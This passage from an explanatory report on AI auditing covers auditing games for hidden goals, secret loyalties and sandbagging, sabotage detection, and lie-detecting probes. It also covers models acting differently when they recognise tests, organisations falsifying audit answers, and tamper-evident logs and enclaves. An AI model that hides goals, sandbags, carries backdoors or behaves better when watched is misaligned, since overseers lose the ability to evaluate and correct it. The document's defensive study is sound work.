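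The result suggests that deeper access helps an auditor, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the training data and how much from the weights. It also rests on one model and four teams, which may have differed in skill as well as access. People cannot replay the game because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company instead had AI agents play it many times. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%. Tools for searching the training data were key to winning, as were interpretability tools, which help an investigator see what is happening inside a model. Anthropic warns that the figures may not carry over to other models, because it had also used this game to develop the agents.

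Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested models that secretly favoured a politician. Black-box audits detected nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and seldom succeeded even then. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out poisoned examples, but when these made up only about 3% of the data, two of its three strongest suspicions were false alarms. The agency's 250 records would be more than 100 times rarer.

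Auditors can sometimes find hidden behaviours without the training data. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI auditor investigative tools, none of which searched the training data. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which used a second AI model to write many different prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. White-box tools did less well and helped with only some of the models. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, but a backdoor may activate only under a condition that the auditor never tests. The gains from the tools also shrank or disappeared when the researchers had trained a model more thoroughly to hide its behaviour.

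Auditors did worse in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to work out which of five models were sandbagging. According to the researchers' summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the auditors classified only one model correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models further.

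Averaging can also hide evidence that auditors have already found. Anthropic uses its Claude models to write code, generate training data and assess other models, so a model that sabotaged this work would be in much the same position as a hostile employee. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor who reviewed the highest-scoring conversations identified all three within two hours. The AI auditor had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but they made too little difference to the averages, partly because all five models misbehaved more than usual.

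### Who can tamper and who can notice

An agency that fears tampering will often let fewer people into C. This reduces the number of people who could alter the records, but also the number who could notice an alteration. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how good people are at noticing alterations.

In an invented example, 40 people can read and change the records in C. Each has a 1% chance of tampering in a given year, and if someone tampers, each of the others has a 10% chance of noticing. The chance that somebody tampers is about 33%, but the chance that all 39 colleagues miss it is less than 2%, so the chance of unnoticed tampering is about 0.5%. If the agency limits access to four people, the chance of tampering falls to about 4%, but the other three would miss it 73% of the time, so the chance of unnoticed tampering rises to nearly 3%.

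A shorter list makes sense for data that nobody reads carefully. If each colleague has only a 1% chance of noticing tampering, cutting the list from 40 people to four reduces the chance of unnoticed tampering from about 22% to about 4%.

The agency can improve on both arrangements by separating permission to change records from permission to read them. If four people can change the records and the other 36 can only read them, and each has a 10% chance of noticing tampering, the chance of unnoticed tampering is below 0.1%. The real benefit would be smaller, because colleagues share assumptions and may all defer to the same manager. If the records concern private individuals or secret operations, the agency may also have good reason not to let 36 more people read them.

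Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about tampering by executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Junior engineers can also do damage, because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than executives.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Information security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping sensitive information secret, from integrity, which means keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted. Banerjee and Aarne apply this distinction to AI, where stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality and planting a backdoor breaches integrity. They argue that integrity has had too little attention. The research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent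 for protecting models from tampering.

A compartment such as C mainly protects confidentiality. A member of C's staff could corrupt its data without any secrets leaking. A public dataset has no confidentiality, but its publisher can still protect its integrity by letting anyone check that their copy matches the original. An agency may have sound confidentiality reasons for keeping an auditor out of C, but its refusal is no evidence that the data in C are intact, and it makes it harder to check.

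### Provenance records and tamper-evident logs

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Banerjee and Aarne propose that AI developers record the source and collection time of their training data and, for AI-written text, which model wrote it. They also propose that developers log every change and filter they apply, require more than one person to approve changes to a dataset, and store the data so that nobody can overwrite it. If an investigator later finds poisoned records, the log can show which step introduced them.

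An insider who can alter the data may also be able to alter the log, so the log needs protection too. A common method uses hashes, which are short strings that a program calculates from files. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different hash. In a tamper-evident log, the software calculates each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry $e_t$: $h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t)$. Anyone who rewrites an old entry therefore changes every hash after it. This exposes the insider only if somebody has kept a recent hash out of the insider's reach. The auditor could keep it without permission to read the records, since the hash, a simple form of cryptographic commitment, does not show them.

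Suppose the records in C arrive in January, the insider alters 250 labels in April, and the agency trains its model in June. The hash of the data in June doesn't match the one from January, so the auditor asks for the log. The log records that one account changed 250 labels in a single evening, without a second person's approval. This doesn't prove tampering, because the insider may have been correcting mistakes. But the auditor can now ask someone with access to C to examine those 250 records, which is far more useful than examining a random sample of 10,000.

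A log helps much less if the records were false when they arrived. If an insider invents cases and enters them in the usual way, the hashes will match and the log will look normal. To find them, someone would have to compare the records with their original sources, such as paper files or the people concerned. An insider who runs the logging system could also falsify the evidence that the auditor receives.

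Developers can also use hashes to protect the finished model. An insider who can't poison the data might secretly train another model and substitute it for the one that passed the tests. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers digitally sign every checkpoint and regularly compare the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version. This is harder during training, because the weights keep changing. Developers could record the weights, data and random seeds at every step, but they acknowledge that this would require an enormous amount of storage. Even a record of the random numbers would not expose the contractor whom Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because no efficient test can distinguish the contractor's numbers from honestly generated ones, so someone else would have to supply the numbers.

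Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note, argues that a company that tracks all its training data can remove poisoned data before training and search the saved data during later audits. Without those records, the company can only examine the finished model, which the author predicts will eventually prove inadequate. In January 2026, the author also suspected that the leading AI companies could not reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another, which would put them in an even worse position. These are one person's judgements, presented as tentative.

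Good records cost money and slow down work. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would create enough friction to deter companies from adopting them. They also propose making it harder for staff to learn how the company filters its data, because an insider who knows what the filters look for can test poisoned records against them until some get through. Separate teams would handle different stages of filtering. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole process. Forethought treats such secrecy as an extra measure, to adopt if experiments show that attackers gain a lot from testing poisoned data against the filters.

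An organisation can check filters without revealing how they work by planting records it knows to be bad and seeing whether the filters catch them. If they miss records they would normally remove, someone may have tampered with the filters. The agency's auditor could write the bad records and ask C's staff to run the test, without needing to see the filters or any of the real records in C.

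## How much access an auditor needs

In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, the only team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data. That may be a reason for auditors to ask for more access, but each extra permission requires the audited organisation to give up some secrecy, security or staff time, so it helps to know which audits need it. Casper and colleagues would give auditors much more access than Cen and Alur would.

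### The argument against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so testing can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. If an auditor tries 10,000 randomly chosen cases and sees no failure, they can still be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases of that kind. That is probably good enough for ordinary mistakes. It is much less reassuring when someone is deliberately searching for an input that makes the model fail, as people do when they try to get around a language model's safeguards.

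Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point that source code does not by itself determine how a trained model behaves, but that does not justify withholding the model.

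Cen and Alur make a better case for black-box audits in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper. They agree that broader access allows deeper audits but think black-box access is often sufficient. The auditor tests the same system that people will use, so the findings certainly apply to it, whereas training data or code support only guesses about its behaviour. The same test also works on any type of model, still works after the developer retrains it, and is cheap enough to repeat often.

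It now looks doubtful that black-box results always match how an AI system behaves in practice. Cen and Alur also wrote that this match is guaranteed, unlike in an audit of people, who may behave differently when they know someone is watching. But Casper and colleagues had already pointed out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Some language models can also recognise tests for themselves.

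An auditor with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made such edits to OpenAI's o3 model in a joint project with OpenAI. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

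Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, but its internal activity showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it has an interest in wider access, but these figures come from Anthropic.

White-box access can also make failures easier to find. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would do most to make the model fail. Without the weights, the auditor has to estimate this from the model's answers, for example by changing one input value at a time. For a model that takes 1,000 input values, that requires about 1,000 extra queries at each step of the search.

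This advantage is smaller for language models, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that black-box methods, including handwritten prompts, work well against these models. But they argue that white-box methods find different failures, often triggered by apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to try. They also note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on freely available models, then trying the results on the commercial ones. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that an auditor can sometimes use them without the weights of the model under audit. In later experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI auditor did better with the best black-box tools than with white-box ones.

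Auditors may also want permission to train the model further. Developers teach language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the knowledge to help, and some further training can reveal this. Outsiders may be able to retrain the model and use this hidden ability to do harm. Casper and colleagues point out that weights leak, that some developers publish them and that others sell further training as a service. Users also find prompts that bring the ability back without any training.

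Casper and colleagues argue for looking inside a model partly because doing so could help rule out problems. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a language model panders to its users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to people who say they are conservative or liberal, but can't be sure that other questions would give the same result. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If no classifier the auditor tries can use that activity to tell the groups apart, that is stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. A better classifier might still succeed, and Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect. Cen and Alur add that white-box audits often need technical specialists, whereas black-box audits may not.

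The two sides disagree most about outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see documents, data and the developer's own test results, so they can design better tests and trace faults to particular decisions. They also expect developers who know someone will examine those decisions to take fewer risks. Cen and Alur reply that access to everything used in training is often unnecessary, because auditors need methods that work for many systems and cannot design a new audit for each one. They accept that black-box tests can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, so they would add limited access to selected material.

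Cen and Alur call the structure of a system without its weights the model skeleton. When the social media company X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, the public learned that about half of the posts the system selected for each user came from accounts the user followed. But nobody could work out from the skeleton alone how X would treat a particular post.

The argument about scale is convincing for a regulator with thousands of hiring tools to check. It is weaker for the few most capable language models, where auditing each one separately seems practical. It is also little help to an auditor who suspects that someone has poisoned the training data.

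The remaining objection is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues think developers can manage it by letting auditors run white-box tests remotely on the developers' computers, without copying the weights, or by having them work in a secure room on site. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. But they concede that such remote access is an unsolved research problem, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from the results of some calculations. They therefore suggest a process for developers to contest particular requests.

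It seems right that auditors should always state what access they had, and that audits needing more scrutiny should come with more access. But a regulator can't work out from these two principles how much a given permission would add to a particular audit.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much evidence it needs. Suppose a rule says that a model's approval rates for two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points. They write such a requirement as a function $g$, which here is the difference in rates minus 5 points, so a model $f$ complies if $g(f) \le 0$. An auditor who presumes compliance needs strong evidence that $g(f) > 0$ before reporting a violation, while one who presumes non-compliance needs strong evidence that $g(f) \le 0$ before passing the model.

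If the auditor measures a gap of 4 points, give or take 3, the true gap could easily be above or below the limit. Whether the model passes then depends on whether the auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has a reason to offer more queries or deeper access, because uncertainty counts against it. A regulator can therefore influence how much access auditors get by choosing the presumption, without listing every permission in advance.

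### An experiment on access, data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho published *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which directly measures how much access helps. Cen had earlier argued for black-box access as the minimum. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's model access, data and computing power together to see whether more of one could make up for less of another.

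The simulated auditor was a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers and then tested it on new ones. The number of weights in the probe represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the score or probabilities behind that output. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

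In one audit, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and deliberately gave them a wide range of gaps. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses. Its score was the mean absolute error, or MAE, which is the average distance between the estimated gaps $\hat\psi_i$ and the true gaps $\psi_i$ over $m$ estimates:

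$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\hat\psi_i - \psi_i|$$

If the true gaps are 10 and 20 points and the auditor estimates 12 and 16, the errors are 2 and 4 points and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 3 points.

With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the MAE by 4 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and an auditor with black-box access already sees the outputs. If the agency with three compartments wants to know whether its model treats two groups alike, its auditor would probably gain more from extra test cases in compartment C than from the weights.

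Another audit tested whether the probe could detect falsified answers. The researchers trained 1,500 small models and simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked for the model's response for one person, the developer instead reported its response for a similar person who got the opposite result. The researchers scored the probe by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

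With outputs alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data and computing power the probe had. A plain "yes" or "no" looks the same whichever person it refers to. Giving the probe the score behind each answer raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, probably because it retains more detail about which person the model actually assessed. Even with all this access, the average AUROC was only about 0.7, although this includes probes with very little data. Going beyond about 100 queries per model made little further difference.

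In the last audit, researchers tested whether a probe could detect when a language model was lying. They used replies from four freely available models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

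With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. Adding one hidden layer raised this to 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and to 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and larger probes helped little. With the text of the replies alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of one model may not suit another.

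The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a subject after the user had stated a harmful purpose. Even with the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and access to hidden layers made the results worse. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the probes may have learned to detect signs of an instruction to deceive, which are missing when a model lies for another reason. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to expect, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to performance in a real audit.

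Two of the three audits used tiny models with artificial data and five input values, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a real hiring or lending system. The probes also learned from hundreds of models or thousands of transcripts with known answers, which few auditors have, and a better method might get more from the same resources. Most importantly, the audits tested only whether it helps to see a model's internal activity, not whether it helps to have the weights, train the model further or read the training data. The results are good evidence against demanding white-box access for every audit, but they do not test much of the case that Casper and colleagues make.

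### When an organisation falsifies its answers

An organisation can easily deceive an auditor if it knows which queries come from the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The organisation runs its usual model on the auditor's cases, changes as few answers as it can to make the groups look equal, and sends the auditor the altered answers. Its users still get the usual model's answers. Regulators often have to announce audits in advance, which gives the organisation time to prepare.

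Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two cases involving Meta, Facebook's parent company. In the first, scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them for research. In the second, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a later study of political polarisation than before it. Neither case proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

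Suppose the auditor sends the agency 10,000 cases, half from each of two groups. The model flags 1,500 people in one group as high risk and 750 in the other. The agency deletes 750 of the first group's flags before it replies, so the auditor finds no gap.

The auditor might notice if they know what happened to these people. Suppose the model is normally wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 people, and that 400 of the 1,500 flags in the first group are among its mistakes. If the agency deletes 750 flags at random, it corrects about 200 mistakes and creates about 550 new ones, so the error rate rises from 10% to 13.5%. An auditor who knows that good models for this task are wrong about 10% of the time would be suspicious. But the agency could instead delete the flags with the lowest model confidence. If these include 350 of the 400 mistakes, the error rate rises only to 10.5%, and the auditor could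 easily mistake the altered results for honest ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analyse this defence mathematically. The auditor collects a labelled dataset $D_a$ and accepts a set of answers $h$ as honest if their error on it, $L(h, D_a)$, is below a threshold $\tau$. They prove that this test fails if the organisation knows what the auditor expects, because it can then choose answers that meet those expectations and show no gap between the groups. Auditors should therefore keep their labels secret and not rely on a public dataset. Even secret labels don't help if they show no gap themselves, because removing the gap from the answers then brings the answers closer to the labels.

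In experiments with US census records and photographs of celebrities, the organisation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor up to 5,000 labelled cases and a threshold based on the most accurate models they could train. In one of four tests, where the model had to recognise whether someone was smiling, the gap the organisation could hide shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three, the organisation could still hide some of the gap, because the tasks were harder and the auditor therefore had to tolerate more errors.

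An auditor who independently knows the right answers for each new model can detect some falsification even with black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho found an AUROC of 0.50 for outputs alone, but their probes had no independent information about those answers.

The analysis also assumes that the organisation recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering. An auditor of a public website can prevent both by sending queries one at a time, as an ordinary user would. The public can't query the agency's scoring system, so its auditor could instead ask for the deployment logs and compare the scores real people received with the answers given during the audit. This comparison is reliable only if nobody has altered the logs.

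An organisation can also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. In the draft doctoral thesis *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot considers a provider that keeps its answers to the audited queries but changes others. In most of the experiments, choosing a type of model that made this easier reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Someone with access to the live system could detect the change by comparing hashes, as Banerjee and Aarne propose. An auditor without that access has to keep testing the model.

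### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed standard levels of access for outsiders who test whether the most advanced models have dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The proposed levels cover what evaluators may do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have.

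- **Access Level 1 (AL1)** gives evaluators black-box access, though to more than the finished product. They can query earlier checkpoints and a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, read its chain of thought and switch off its safety filters. The developer tells them which hazardous topics the training data covered and what safeguards it uses. They have at least 20 business days.
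- **Access Level 2 (AL2)** adds grey-box access. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words. The developer also describes its own tests in detail. The minimum time is the same.
- **Access Level 3 (AL3)** adds white-box access to the model's internal activity, full reports of the developer's tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Evaluators have more than 20 business days.

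Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think the leading companies could already provide AL2. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week at most. Brundage and colleagues wrote in the same month that outsiders' access still depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to black-box queries.

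The levels are useful shorthand, but they combine permissions that an auditor may need separately. Someone looking for poisoned data needs the records much more than the model's internal activity. Even AL3 includes only a breakdown of the data and an account of how the developer selected it, so the agency's auditor still could not read the records in compartment C. Charnock and colleagues do say that companies need not offer the same level for every kind of access. They also acknowledge that they had to rely on public information about current practice and that others may interpret the EU code differently.

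They argue that one kind of access generally cannot replace another. For example, they expect a backdoor to be very hard to find with black-box access, even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. That is plausible if the backdoor came from tampering with the random numbers used in training, but if it came from poisoned records, an evaluator with the dataset might find them. Goyal, Cen and Ho found that some resources can replace others, but they were comparing access with data and computing power. For an audit of fairness gaps, it seems reasonable to offer more queries instead of white-box access, but extra queries are a poor substitute if the auditor suspects falsified answers.

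Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to see a model's internal activity by default whenever they have reason to suspect that the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

### Which access answers which question

An investigation after an incident has different needs from an audit before release. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) contrasts a company that uses another firm's model with a regulator called in after an incident. The company typically has logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but not the weights or training data. The regulator starts with only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more. The paper calls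 the company's access grey-box, although the logs count as outside-the-box access as Casper and colleagues define it.

The table below gives the least access likely to answer some common audit questions. These entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no level of access guarantees that an auditor will find a well-hidden backdoor.

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | What can still go wrong |
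|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Black-box, with enough queries | The organisation may falsify its answers |
| Has the organisation falsified its answers? | Black-box with secret labelled data, or a view of the model's internal activity | Careful falsification can escape both checks |
| Is a language model lying? | Grey-box, with at least one hidden layer | Probes often miss unfamiliar kinds of lie |
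| Does a model behave better when it recognises a test? | Grey-box, with permission to edit its chain of thought | The model may recognise a test without mentioning it |
| Could further training bring out a dangerous ability? | Grey-box, with permission to train the model | The auditor may use too little training or the wrong kind |
| Are training records wrong or poisoned? | Outside-the-box, including the records themselves | Poisoned records can look normal |
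| What did the system do during an incident? | Outside-the-box, including deployment logs | Someone may have altered the logs |
| Did the developer act responsibly? | Outside-the-box, including documents, internal test results and staff | Staff may leave important decisions out of the records |

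## Checking data and models without seeing them

An auditor who suspects that records in compartment C are wrong or poisoned would ideally read them, but the agency may have good reason to refuse. Several techniques let the auditor get an answer to an agreed question about the data or the model while learning little else. They differ in how much the auditor must still take on trust and in how well they work on large models.

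### Remote execution

With remote execution, the auditor sends a program to the data instead of receiving the data. The non-profit OpenMined develops free software for this called PySyft, and its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the steps. The owner puts the real data on a server and gives the auditor mock data, invented records in the same format. The auditor writes an audit program, tests it on the mock data and submits it. The owner reads the program and, if they approve it, runs it on the real data. Only the result leaves the server.

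Government statisticians already use a process similar to remote execution. At the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, approved researchers write their analysis at a secure computer. An employee then reviews the analysis, runs it and sends them the output. With remote execution, researchers don't have to travel to a secure computer. It is also more flexible than an ordinary programming interface, which accepts only the kinds of request its designers planned for.

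The agency's auditor could write a program that compares the model's scores for people in C with what later happened to them, and returns only the number of errors. Staff in C would read the program to make sure it doesn't copy records into the result. But the mock data may lack problems found in the real data. If staff invent records with plausible incomes, the auditor won't learn that the real form turns blank incomes into zeros, and probably won't make the program check for it.

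Remote execution protects the owner better than it protects the auditor. The auditor must trust that the owner loaded the real data, left nothing out and returned the true result. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the owner can also refuse any question, and suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research.

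Beers and Toner describe a 2023 trial at the French video platform Dailymotion. It was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed to counter extremist content after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Outside researchers ran a program on data about the videos Dailymotion's algorithm recommended, and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. LinkedIn also took part, and outsiders could query about 70 million rows of its data, according to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software. Only four outside researchers had access to the two platforms, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website.

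Beers and Toner say the Dailymotion trial avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. The method takes little more computing than running the same analysis in-house, so the main burden is probably the time staff spend reading each program. That burden could become serious if an auditor has hundreds of questions.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read, which removes much of the need to trust the operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave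 holds in memory, so anyone who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.

The chip also calculates a hash of the software in the enclave and signs the hash with its private key. This signed statement is called an attestation. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can calculate the expected hash and compare it with the signed one.

An auditor with secret test questions and a company with a secret model can use an enclave as follows:

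1. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software.
2. Both request an attestation and check that the enclave is running that software.
3. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the questions in the same way. Each approves the other's code.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.
5. The enclave shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

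Sometimes the code is secret as well. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the enclave makes sure that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Google announced the first test of this kind on one of its own commercial models in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the outside evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights and that Google could not see their questions. The questions came from unpublished test sets belonging to MLCommons, an industry group, and Singapore's AI safety institute. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024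 trial protected no real secrets.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the largest system in these trials, is one of Google's smaller models. The leading models run on many chips at once, and this pilot does not show that the method works for them. In 2025, Beers and Toner expected that extending the method to the largest models would take a lot of engineering but no new basic research. They may be somewhat optimistic, because they work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support.

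An enclave would make it much harder for the agency to falsify its answers, because its staff would not see the auditor's cases and could not edit the results. But they could load a fairer model for the audit and go on using the old one. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to prevent this. Their procedure has three steps:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer first makes a compressed version inside an enclave, which attests that the small model came from the large one.
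2. The enclave runs the audit and publishes the result in a public log, with hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data.
3. When people later use the model, it runs in an enclave that checks its hash against the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

With this arrangement, someone the agency rated as high risk could prove in court which model had scored them. The compressed model is a weak point because it may behave differently from the original.

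The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in enclaves that had no graphics processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original. Newer enclaves include graphics processors, as Google's pilot did. Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 publication, put the computing overhead of these enclaves at less than 5%.

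Everyone involved still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of the chip's software are secret and nobody outside the company can rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the machine's operator would have to collude to defeat the protection. In the pilot, the operator was Google, the company from which the evaluators wanted to hide their questions. Enclaves are meant for this situation, but a cautious evaluator might still prefer another company's machines.

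Enclaves can also have unintended flaws, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks that exploit them. They suggest running the same audit in enclaves from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but increases the risk to the secrets, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model.

### Commitments and hash trees

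Cryptography can establish some facts about data without special hardware. To make a commitment, the owner publishes a hash, which is a short string calculated from the data and a random number. Nobody can work out the data from the hash, and the owner cannot later find different data that match it. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

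Suppose the agency commits to all 1,000,000 of its records in January. It could publish one hash of the whole file, but anyone checking a single record would then need the entire file. A hash tree avoids this. The agency hashes each record together with a random number, arranges the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}})$$

This leaves 500,000 hashes. The agency keeps pairing and hashing until only one hash, the root, is left. That takes 20 rounds in all, because $2^{19}$ is 524,288 and $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. The agency fills the empty places in the tree with blanks and gives the root to the auditor.

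The agency can now prove that any record belonged to the committed dataset by supplying 20 hashes, one from each level of the tree. The checker hashes the record with its random number, combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other 19. The final result should equal the root. With hashes of 32 bytes, a common size, the proof takes up 640 bytes. To pass off a different record, the agency would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a good modern hash function.

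The agency's auditor could use this to organise a check of compartment C, choosing 10,000 positions at random and asking an independent reviewer with access to C to read the records there. If C's staff replaced a poisoned record with a clean one before handing it over, the clean one would not lead to the root. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to trust the staff to supply the right records, and the auditor doesn't have to see the records.

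The 20 hashes show that a record has not changed since January, but not that it was correct then. If an insider altered 250 labels in December, the agency built the tree from the altered labels, and each of them will have a valid proof. The tree also does not show that the agency trained its model on these records.

Hash trees take little computation, since an ordinary computer can hash a million records in seconds. They also work on far larger collections, such as the public logs of websites' security certificates.

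### Zero-knowledge proofs

A hash tree proves only that a record belongs to a dataset, so someone still has to read the record to learn what it contains. A zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact about committed data or weights without revealing them. For example, the agency could prove that, according to the committed records, its model gives the wrong score to 20% of the people in C. A proof of a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing the check.

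*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs for both training and auditing. The owner commits to the training data and uses public random numbers to decide the order of the records. After training, it publishes a commitment to the weights and a proof that they resulted from training on those records in that order. An auditor can then send any question that a program can answer from the data and weights. If the owner agrees to answer, it publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the committed data and weights.

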